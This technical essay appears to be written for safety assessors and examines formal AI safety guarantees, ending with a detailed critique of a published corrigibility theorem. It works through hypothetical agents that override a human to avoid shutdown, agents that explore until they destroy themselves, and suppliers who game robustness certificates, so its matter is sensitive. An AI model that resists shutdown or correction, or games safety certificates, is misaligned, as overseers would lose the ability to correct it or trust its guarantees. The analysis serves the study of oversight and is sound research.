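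Even when the gap is zero, training can return a policy that exceeds the limit. Each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so the agent's expected number of attempts is always 10,000 times its probability of failure. At λ = 10,000, the two terms that depend on the policy therefore cancel, and the expression equals 100 for every policy. The best reward within the limit is also 100 attempts, so the gap is zero. But waiting forever, making 100 attempts and always proceeding all score the same, so a perfect optimiser could return any of them.

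Adjusting the penalty during training does not guarantee a policy that meets the 1% limit either. When the penalty is just below 10,000, the best policy is to always proceed, which raises the penalty sharply. When it is just above, the best policy is to wait, which lowers the penalty slowly. The algorithm would therefore proceed in about one round in 63 and wait in the rest. The probability of failure averaged over all rounds is the required 1%, but the operator deploys the policy from only one round. If training stops on a round that proceeds, that policy has a 63% chance of failure. Picking a round at random keeps the overall risk at 1%, but the operator still has a one in 63 chance of getting that policy.

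Real policies are neural networks, which cannot represent every rule exactly. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in each state, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss in the dual value by

(B + Λ) ε / (1 − γ)

where B is the largest reward and Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. They conclude that using a network costs almost nothing. That is true for small enough ε, but strict safety limits require it to be very small. For their discounted constraint with a 1% tolerance, γ = 0.99 and a protected window of 100 steps, ε has to be at most about 4 in 100,000. Otherwise no policy can satisfy the stricter version, and the bound does not apply.

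Their convergence theorem also assumes that each round of training comes within a fixed distance of the best possible score, and it bounds the dual value. An assessor should treat a zero duality gap as a reason to expect the algorithm to find a good trade-off, and should ask for the measured failure rate of the exact policy the supplier will deploy.

### Allowing an error in one direction

Numerical methods always involve some error, but a supplier can design them to err on the side of safety. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a drone's clearance *g* from a wall can ever reach zero, and the equations involve sines and exponentials. No algorithm can answer every such question exactly, because a computer that calculates a number digit by digit may never determine whether it is zero or just very close to zero.

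A δ-decision procedure avoids this by allowing an error of δ in one of its two answers. For a bounded problem, it returns either

- "no": no state has g ≤ 0, or
- "δ-yes": some state has g ≤ δ.

The answer "no" is exact. If δ is 1 centimetre, "δ-yes" means the drone either hits the wall or comes within a centimetre of it. When the smallest clearance is between zero and 1 centimetre, both answers are true and the procedure may return either. An engineer who treats every "δ-yes" as a failure will reject some safe designs but never approve an unsafe one.

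The protection depends on how the supplier phrases the question. If the supplier asks whether some setting of the controls keeps the clearance at or above zero, a "δ-yes" guarantees only that the clearance is at least −1 centimetre, so a collision is still possible. The supplier can correct this by asking for a clearance of at least δ. An assessor should therefore check which answer the safety claim relies on, and whether δ is small compared with the margins in the physical design.

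The verification competition had a similar problem with tolerances. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a property's conditions by a small amount. One tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample with an input slightly outside the permitted region, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, the rules have required inputs to meet the original conditions exactly. If the network's output meets the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate category. The tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

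### When computers round the numbers

Most certificates rest on theorems about real numbers, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that this rounding can make a certified radius larger than the true one. They found inputs within the certified radius that changed the answers of linear classifiers, whose certificates are exact in theory, and of a neural network checked by a prominent verifier. They still found such inputs, though less often, when they measured distances with rigorous bounds instead of ordinary rounded arithmetic.

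Subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius does not reliably correct for rounding error, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic that allows for rounding, so each calculated range is certain to contain the exact result. These ranges are outer approximations, like the bounds on a network's output, and are sound for the same reason.

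The evidence about randomised smoothing is more mixed. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce Jin and colleagues' result for it. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have counted narrow votes that went the wrong way by chance, which repeated attempts make more likely. The false certificates Voráček and Hein found came from classifiers they had designed to produce them. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, correcting the procedure hardly changed the certified radii.

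They therefore emphasise the risk of deliberate fraud. A dishonest supplier who knew the test images could build a classifier that gets impressive certificates on them but has little real robustness. Using fresh test images would make this harder, and a sound certification procedure removes the loophole.

Their procedure rounds the noisy images to a fixed grid of values and uses random integers to draw those values directly from the correct probabilities. For 100,000 noisy copies of a standard ImageNet photograph, the chance that any value differs from an exact draw is below 4 in a million. If the supplier reuses the same noise for every photograph, certifying one takes 8.67 seconds, compared with 8.65 for the usual method. Certificates for different images may then fail together, but the union bound on the chance of any false certificate still holds.

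Voráček and Hein add that developers can also make relaxation-based verifiers sound under rounding, and often do. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, and that the same network can give slightly different outputs depending on the software and the order of operations. A supplier should be able to state which arithmetic the proof covers, and show either that the deployed network uses it or that the proof leaves enough margin for the difference.

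## Regret bounds when a mistake cannot be undone

A certificate for a finished network no longer applies once further training changes the weights. For a system that keeps learning while it works, theorists usually prove a regret bound instead, which limits the learner's total shortfall against a reference policy. Many of these bounds grow in proportion to √T, where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, such a bound limits the shortfall over a million steps to 1,000, or 0.001 per step, and the per-step limit approaches zero as T grows.

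If each failure adds 1 to regret and the learner can recover, a regret bound of 1,000 allows about a thousand failures. An irreversible failure can happen only once, so if it also adds just 1, a learner that is certain to fail can still satisfy the bound. The bound is more informative if every step after the failure adds another 1. Failing in the first half of a million-step run would then add at least 500,000, so a learner that never does better than the reference has at most a 0.2% chance of failing that early. But a learner that is certain to fail in the last 1,000 steps can still satisfy the bound.

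### Why the proofs assume recovery

Suppose a learner has two untried actions, one leading permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward. The learner can only guess, so its expected regret is about T/2, where T is the length of the run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains that such traps make it impossible to guarantee sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than T) without further assumptions, even if the learner has only a finite list of possible environments to consider.

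Most theorems assume that the learner can recover from any mistake, so it can safely try everything. This assumption is often stated in a single technical word.

| Wording in the theorem | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| "ergodic" or "communicating" | the learner can get from any state to any other |
| "weakly communicating" | the same, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good |
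| "episodic" or "resettable" | someone restores the starting conditions after each episode |
| "bounded rewards", with inputs that do not depend on past actions | a mistake affects one step and costs a limited amount |
| "asymptotically optimal", or regret measured from the learner's current state | only what the learner can still achieve counts |

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a robot that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back up. A communicating model assumes the robot can always get back up. Under the measure in the last row of the table, an agent that destroys itself at step 10 has a perfect score from step 11 onwards, because no policy could do better from there.

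The model of the agent that always proceeds is not communicating, because the agent cannot leave the failed state. Adding to the model a technician who repairs the agent after each failure would make the model communicating, and the usual bounds would then apply. An assessor would need to check whether the real deployment has such a technician.

### Exploring until something breaks

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret because it doesn't count past disasters against the agent, but it is still dangerous. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible in every computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent will either destroy itself or reach a point where it can no longer do so, which the paper calls incapacitation.

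Suppose the agent has stopped trying some action, such as jumping off a cliff. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more jump earns the highest reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop jumping. If each jump has at least some fixed chance of destroying it, it is certain to destroy itself eventually. (The proof assumes that the real environment offers no near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.)

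The result does not cover an agent that weighs the possible gain from exploring against the possible loss. A Bayesian agent may decide that more exploration is not worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. They also explain why assuming recoverability is a particularly risky simplification. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

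### Making total risk the objective

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. At each step, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. Nobody can observe a probability of catastrophe directly, so the learner never sees payoffs. It learns only from the mentor's answers and does not need to see any failures.

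Regret is now a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, and any bound that keeps growing with T eventually becomes vacuous. The total regret has to approach zero, and driving the average risk per step to zero is not enough to ensure this. A risk of 1/√T per step, for example, is only 0.001 in a run of a million steps, but the learner would have almost no chance of surviving the run.

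The total risk approaches zero as the *planned* length of the run, T, grows, because the algorithm is more cautious at every step when T is larger. Risk still accumulates within any one run, so the guarantee does not cover a deployment that continues past T. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues suggests that standard techniques remove the need to know T in advance. That cannot be right for total risk, because a learner that does not know how long the run will be takes the same risk in its first thousand steps however long it continues. Its total risk therefore cannot approach zero unless it takes no avoidable risk.

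### When asking for help is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. In the worst case, such a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the inputs into many sections and picks the right action for each one independently, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. If there are 10,000 sections and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the learner guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. If inputs range from 0 to 1 and the payoff changes no faster than the input, each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner's chance of surviving the run is only about 1 in 77,000.

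The positive result uses the same limit on how quickly risk can change, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the learner applies the mentor's answer for one input to another, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The result also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. This requirement excludes the example above, where the class becomes more complex as the number of sections grows.

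Their algorithm runs a standard learning method, which proposes an action and occasionally asks the mentor at random. The algorithm then finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is too far away, the learner asks for help. The standard method limits the number of mistakes and the distance check limits the cost of each, so

added risk ≤ number of mistakes × L × distance threshold

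For inputs described by a single number, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 mistakes in a million-step run and asks on 10% of steps. Each mistake adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1%. In a billion-step run, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but each adds a risk of only 1 in a million, so the total falls to 0.1%.

On the same rough calculation, the operator's 10,000-step run would have an added risk of 4.6%, and the learner would ask on 22% of steps. More complicated inputs make this much worse. If *n* numbers describe an input, the added risk shrinks only as

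T^(−1/(2n+1))

With ten numbers, getting it down to 1% would take about 10⁴² steps. The theorem is important because it shows that safe learning is possible without recovery, but a supplier who relies on it needs to calculate the bound, including its constants, for the actual deployment.

### Earning reward where traps exist

The 2024 model deals only with avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs. The 2025 paper extends it to Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets, where the learner also has to earn reward. The extended model compares the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor, so a learner that ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven earns less reward than the mentor at every later step.

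Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T. They take any method that learns from constant feedback, adapt it to occasional feedback, and add the distance check so that it avoids catastrophe. They also show that if an algorithm's added risk of catastrophe is small in every permitted environment, its reward regret is at most T + 1 times that risk. This is because a learner whose actions have nearly the same effects as the mentor's also reaches much the same states.

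The final bound on reward is therefore only sublinear. Over a million steps, with states described by one number, it is about 32,000 before constants and logarithms, so by itself it would allow an irreversible failure that is certain to happen in the last 3% of the run. The same algorithm also satisfies the bound on total risk, and an assessor should ask for that bound.

These proofs make assumptions about the mentor and about similarity instead of assuming recoverability. The mentor must be available at every step and follow a fixed policy. That policy need not be optimal, because regret is measured against it. As with any reference policy, an operator therefore needs separate evidence of how often the mentor fails.

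The similarity assumption is that the mentor's action in one state has nearly the same effects in a nearby state. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure of distance must place them far apart. The learner does not need to know how to represent states or the value of L, but it does need exact distances to the states it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. They also assume that the learner observes the full state. They acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

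Kosoy's earlier result doesn't need distances because it assumes finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. Under these assumptions, the learner can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

Some deployments have no mentor. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which is always safe. Losses can be arbitrarily large, but they grow at most in proportion to an input's distance from familiar ones. The learner does nothing when that distance exceeds ln T, where T is the number of steps (ln T is about 14 for a million steps). Within that distance, it acts until the evidence shows that acting is harmful. This gives sublinear regret if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the learner still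 discovers some harms by causing them. Liaw and Plaut concede that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any loss, so the result would not protect an agent whose first failure is permanent.

### Pessimism about anything new

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps a set of the most probable theories, like the guardrail in the Bayesian harm bound. The set is just large enough to cover a share β of the total probability. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across these theories, which requires no measure of distance. If every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, the agent asks its mentor what to do. It also sometimes asks when the mentor seems likely to do better.

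Take any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The true theory has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event, and then predicts zero reward forever. The data so far cannot distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the agent probably keeps the twin on its list and avoids the event, even if nobody has ever described the event to it. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

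(1 − β) / (c w)

where *w* is the true theory's prior probability and *c* is the twin's prior divided by *w*. If each extra bit of description halves the prior and the event takes 20 bits to describe, *c* is about one in a million. Even with *w* at one half, limiting the chance to 1% requires β to be within 5 billionths of 1. If the true theory takes 100 bits, β has to be within about 8 × 10⁻³⁹ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which could raise *w* considerably.

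They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and rarely needs to ask for help, but they do not show how quickly this happens. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the agent and adds a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers theories in which they can fall to −L. Once it regularly gets high rewards, trying something new can gain it little but, under those theories, could lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times to explore.

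If L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the number of bits needed to describe an event and C is an unknown constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The agent also does at least about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) steps. That comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so it can hold even after a disaster, and protection against disasters has to come from the first result.

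Under the theorem's schedule, the agent needs a great deal of help from mentors. With γ = 0.99, exploration alone puts mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and that share takes about 150 trillion steps to fall to 1%. The expected number of safety takeovers has a limit that does not depend on T, but for a 20-bit event and a 100-bit true theory, that limit is about 7 billion, even if C is zero. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent exactly, and that it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones.

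Both safety results concern who takes the final step towards a disaster, and do not rule out the disaster itself. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more reward, so the agent learns to favour heads. If the agent makes most of the choices, an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased, an event that a mentor acting alone would rarely cause. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the decisive choice to the mentor, who then causes the event by an ordinary toss.

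A mentor with a perfect record can still complete a disaster that the agent set up. Ebtekar and Cohen note that mentors inherit the consequences of earlier actions, and may be powerless to stop a successor that the agent built without the same restrictions. Tests of a mentor should therefore include taking over partway through a run, in situations the agent created.

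## Checking a published corrigibility theorem step by step

A mentor can prevent a disaster only if the agent lets the mentor take over. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a proof that an agent can remain corrigible over many rounds, even if some of what it has learned is wrong. The theorem combines a discount, a fixed horizon, learned scores and weighted penalties, so most of the checks an assessor might make apply to it.

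The latest version appeared in February 2026, in the proceedings of a machine ethics workshop at the AAAI conference. Nayebi changed the "do nothing" baseline in two of the utilities. The July 2025 baseline assumed that the world stays the same when the assistant does nothing. The new one lets the world change on its own, so the utilities no longer penalize the assistant for changes it did not cause. The analysis below uses the new baseline. The formulas in the multi-round theorem are the same in both versions.

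### The five utilities

Nayebi takes the definition of corrigibility from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent its shutdown or bring it about, creates only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task.

An assistant and a human play a game in which neither sees the whole state of the world. In each round, the assistant can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, propose an action and wait for the human's decision, or shut itself down. Its reward is a weighted sum of five utilities.

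| Utility | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | α₁ | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down unasked |
| Switch access | α₂ | 0 if the chance that the switch works is the same as after doing nothing, down to −1 |
| Truthfulness | α₃ | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 |
| Caution | α₄ | 0 if a set of side-effect measures is the same as after doing nothing, down to −1 |
| Task | α₅ | between −B and B |

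The weights fall from α₁ to α₅, and three conditions keep them far enough apart:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest non-zero caution penalty. With B = 1 and c = 1, the weights 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy all three.

### What holds in a single round

The one-round theorem states that every optimal assistant waits for approval, preserves the switch, makes only true statements, avoids side effects and then does its task as well as it can.

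The result about waiting holds. With the weights above, replacing an unapproved action with waiting gains 20 in deference and can lose at most 8 in truthfulness, 3 in caution and 2 in the task. The proof assumes that waiting never harms the switch, but an approved action might, which would lose another 5. The losses total at most 18, less than the gain of 20, so the assistant waits whatever it has observed and however the human tends to reply.

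The truthfulness result is weaker than stated, because the assistant cannot always tell which statements are true. Suppose it is 99% sure that an action is safe, and a nervous overseer will approve the action only if the assistant says so. The statement loses an expected 0.08 in truthfulness and can gain nearly 1 in task utility, so the optimal assistant makes it and is wrong 1% of the time. The proof replaces only the false statements, which the assistant could not do without seeing the hidden state. Scoring a statement as true only if it follows from what the assistant has observed would fix this. The caution result needs a similar change.

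The third condition becomes demanding when side effects are small. For the agent that always proceeds, one attempt lowers the chance that it still works by 0.0001. If that is the only side-effect measure, α₄ has to be more than 20,000 times α₅. For small penalties, the 2026 version suggests either rounding every non-zero penalty up to a minimum size, which is conservative, or ignoring penalties below a threshold, which could let every attempt through.

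Corrigibility does not ensure a good outcome either. Nayebi proves this with an overseer who approves everything, including harmful actions. Expected task utility is at least zero if stopping has an expected value of at least zero and the overseer always shuts the assistant down when acting looks worse than stopping.

### The theorem for many rounds

In the multi-round game, the assistant maximises the discounted sum of its weighted rewards over T rounds. A failure is a round in which it acts or shuts down without approval, makes a false statement or incurs a caution penalty. The theorem uses a margin for each kind of failure:

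- deference: Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- truthfulness: Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- caution: Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

A margin is the least the assistant gains, within the round, by correcting that failure. For the sample weights the margins are 7, 3 and 1. Correcting a failure can also change every later reward. No round's reward is larger in size than B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, so the later change is worth at most

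ε₀ = 2B_max γ / (1 − γ)

The theorem requires all three margins to exceed ε₀. It combines two kinds of error into E = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ), where ε_ctrl is the planner's shortfall from the best policy and ε_model is the largest error in the learned reward. With K = 1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀), and sums running from t = 0 to T − 1, it concludes:

1. P(any failure) ≤ E K Σ γ⁻ᵗ
2. P(L ever exceeds λ, given no failure) ≤ exp(−λ²/2T), where L is a meter from 0 to 1 of how much control people have lost
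3. net benefit ≥ (g − B)S − P(2B/(1 − γ) + (g − B)S), where S = Σ γᵗ, P is the limit from the first conclusion, and g is the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure

Net benefit is the expected discounted task utility minus the amount immediate shutdown would have given. The theorem covers successors by assumption, since the game gives every new agent the same utilities.

One line of the proof does not follow as printed. The proof first subtracts ε₀ in full and later subtracts only ε₀ times the probability of the failure. The smaller subtraction is correct, because correcting a failure changes later rewards only in runs where the failure would have happened. Once that line is fixed, the first conclusion follows for any failure the assistant can recognise before moving.

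### Which discounts the theorem allows

The requirement on the margins limits γ severely:

1. Since c is at most 1, Δ₃ is below α₄.
2. Since α₁, α₂ and α₃ all exceed α₄, B_max is above 4α₄.
3. Therefore ε₀ is above 8α₄γ/(1 − γ).
4. The theorem needs Δ₃ > ε₀, so α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). This gives 1 − γ > 8γ, or γ < 1/9.

Using the deference margin as well gives a tighter limit. The weights α₂, α₃ and α₄ all exceed ε₀. For Δ₁ to exceed ε₀, 2α₁ must be above ε₀ + 2α₃ + α₄, and therefore above 4ε₀. This puts α₁ above 2ε₀ and B_max above 5ε₀. Since 5ε₀ equals 10B_max γ/(1 − γ), γ must be below 1/11, or about 0.091. For the sample weights, with B_max = 23 and a caution margin of 1, γ must be below 1/47.

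At γ = 1/11, the effective horizon is 1.1 rounds. Reinforcement learning commonly uses a γ of about 0.99, which gives an ε₀ of 4,554 for the sample weights.

In the appendix, Nayebi puts the limit on γ at 1/3 when c = 1. That figure comes from raising α₄ while holding the larger weights fixed, but those weights must rise too, which increases ε₀. For larger γ, Nayebi recommends clipping the rewards. If clipping keeps each round's reward between −r and r, correcting a failure gains at most 2r within the round, while by the same calculation, later rewards can change by up to 2rγ/(1 − γ) in total. When γ is at least 1/2, this possible later change is at least as large as the maximum gain, so clipping cannot help.

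### How the bound grows with the number of rounds

A small γ makes the sum in the failure bound very large. At γ = 0.1, the sum is over a billion for ten rounds, and γ has to be even smaller than that because its limit is 1/11. At γ = 0.09, which some weights allow, the sum grows as follows.

| Rounds | Σ γ⁻ᵗ | Largest E × K that guarantees a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0008 |
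| 3 | 136 | 0.00007 |
| 5 | 17,000 | 0.0000006 |
| 10 | 2.8 billion | 0.0000000000035 |

Nayebi's own summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes the failure probability as degrading linearly rather than exponentially. The bound is linear in the error but exponential in the number of rounds.

### Average error and worst error

The abstract states a bound that holds when each utility is "*learned* to mean-squared error ε", but the theorem requires a limit on the error for every possible history.

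With the sample weights, the one-round version of the bound limits the chance of failure to about 1.5 × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). Suppose the learned deference score is exact except on one history in a million, where it gives 1 instead of −1. Its mean squared error is only 0.000004. But ε_model is 20, because the error of 2 on that history is multiplied by deference's weight of 10, so the bound is far above 1 and guarantees nothing. Even with a perfect planner, limiting the chance of failure to 1% would require the learned reward to be within 0.0017 of the true reward on every history.

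The July 2025 version proposed building the scores from existing tools, such as question sets that test factual accuracy. Those tools measure average performance, so they cannot supply ε_model. Nayebi dropped these proposals from the 2026 version, which states that the results are not a "turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### Loss of control and net benefit

For λ = 0.5 and 100 rounds, the upper limit on the probability of losing control is exp(−0.00125), or about 99.9%. Because the meter cannot go above 1, the formula never gives a limit below about 61%, even for a single round.

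The proof also assumes that no move raises the expected meter reading more than doing nothing would. None of the five utilities includes the meter, so an approved, truthful action with no measured side effects can still raise it. If a supplier established that assumption separately, a much better bound would follow, by the same argument as for a barrier function whose average never rises:

P(L ever reaches λ) ≤ L₀/λ

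Here L₀ is the starting value. A meter that starts at 0.01 would have at most a 2% chance of reaching 0.5, no matter how long the run lasts.

The net-benefit result allows no error at all. Nayebi notes that its limit on E is meaningful only if g ≥ B. But task utility never exceeds B, so g would have to equal B, and the permitted error is then exactly zero. Every round without a failure would also have to earn the maximum possible utility. The cause is a pessimistic step in the proof, which credits immediate shutdown with the full value B in every round. If shutdown is worth 0, the expected benefit is non-negative whenever

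P(any failure) ≤ g / (B + g)

With g at a quarter of B, that permits a failure probability of 20%.

### Checking an agent that someone has modified

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, one could build an agent that runs it and violates corrigibility if and only if the program finishes. If a checker for corrigibility existed, one could use it on this agent to determine whether the program finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

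Nayebi concludes that no oversight protocol can certify safety over an unlimited horizon. This is true of a protocol that has to handle every possible agent, but particular agents can be easy to certify. For example, a simple proof shows that the policy "always wait" never fails in the two-state model.

Nayebi describes a "decidable island" in which the number of steps is fixed and an efficient randomised test determines whether the probability of a violation is zero. The test repeatedly simulates the agent, adds noise to the results for privacy, and returns "safe" if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4.

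A test like this cannot distinguish a zero probability of failure from a small one. The agent that always proceeds has a 9.5% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, yet running more simulations only makes it more likely to be classified as safe. The agent would typically pass at any horizon up to about 2,800 steps.

The claim would still fail with a better sampling test. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Its chance of misbehaving would be zero exactly when no values make the formula true. An efficient test of whether that chance is zero would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which, like verifying a neural network, is NP-hard.

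As in the two-button example, sampling would be enough if every possible violation were known to have at least some minimum probability. The simulator would also have to match the deployment.

Nayebi adds that an audit can keep the model's weights secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a claim is true without revealing anything else. But in Nayebi's argument for this, the developer sends nothing and the auditor runs the test alone. The auditor therefore needs a working copy of the agent, so the argument does not show that a developer could hide the weights from the auditor.

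In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi recommended repeated audits instead of a universal safety filter, and said the acceptable probability of failure depends on the deployment. Both points are reasonable, although the risk remaining after each audit adds up over the deployment.

### Nayebi's defence and a possible repair

The July 2025 version lists four open problems: measuring honesty and side effects beyond short chats, setting the weights automatically, handling open-ended actions, and fitting the guarantees to policy requirements. It also suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but no choice of weights satisfies the published theorem when γ is above 1/11.

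A commenter on Nayebi's summary doubted that ranked goals work under uncertainty, because an agent that is never quite certain about its first priority may spend all its effort on it and ignore the rest. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are one-step tests, which the assistant can pass in every round without predicting the future. Only the task utility depends on future rounds, and it ranks last, so discounting does not push the assistant to compromise safety. The commenter agreed about the formalism but thought the difficulty would be making a real AI short-sighted in this way.

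The defence leaves out what happens after a shutdown. The deference utility is 0 when the assistant makes none of its three moves, which suggests that an assistant gets no deference utility in the rounds after it is shut down. Suppose the human will shut it down if it waits now, but would approve its proposals from the next round on. With the sample weights, and leaving task utility aside, the assistant loses at most 28 by overriding the human. Each later round of waiting adds 10, so at γ = 0.99 three such rounds make up for the loss.

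A change to the rewards would make the defence work. The designer could give an assistant that has shut down on request the full safety score in every remaining round. Suppose also that every round offers a move that passes all four tests, and that the assistant can tell which moves pass. It then never gains later safety reward by failing now. A failure costs at least cα₄, and the task can repay at most 2Bα₅/(1 − γ), so an optimal assistant never fails if

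cα₄ > 2Bα₅ / (1 − γ)

This is possible for any γ below 1, because separating safety from the task lets the designer shrink the task's weight without changing the others. At γ = 0.99, with B and c equal to 1, α₄ has to be more than 200 times α₅.

With errors, the same argument gives

P(any failure) ≤ E / (γᵀ⁻¹ (cα₄ − 2Bα₅/(1 − γ)))

For 100 rounds at γ = 0.99, the horizon factor is 2.7 instead of billions. With weights of 600, 500, 400, 300 and 1 and a perfect planner, a 1% limit would require the learned reward to be accurate to within about 0.0009 on every history, roughly a millionth of what a safe round earns. As with any worst-case limit on a learned score, this accuracy is realistic only for small controllers.

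*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a different way to remove the incentive to resist correction. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block an update without giving anything up, and receives that predicted reward when it accepts the update. It makes these predictions short-sightedly. An extension covers any new agents it creates, a case that Nayebi's theorem handles by assumption.
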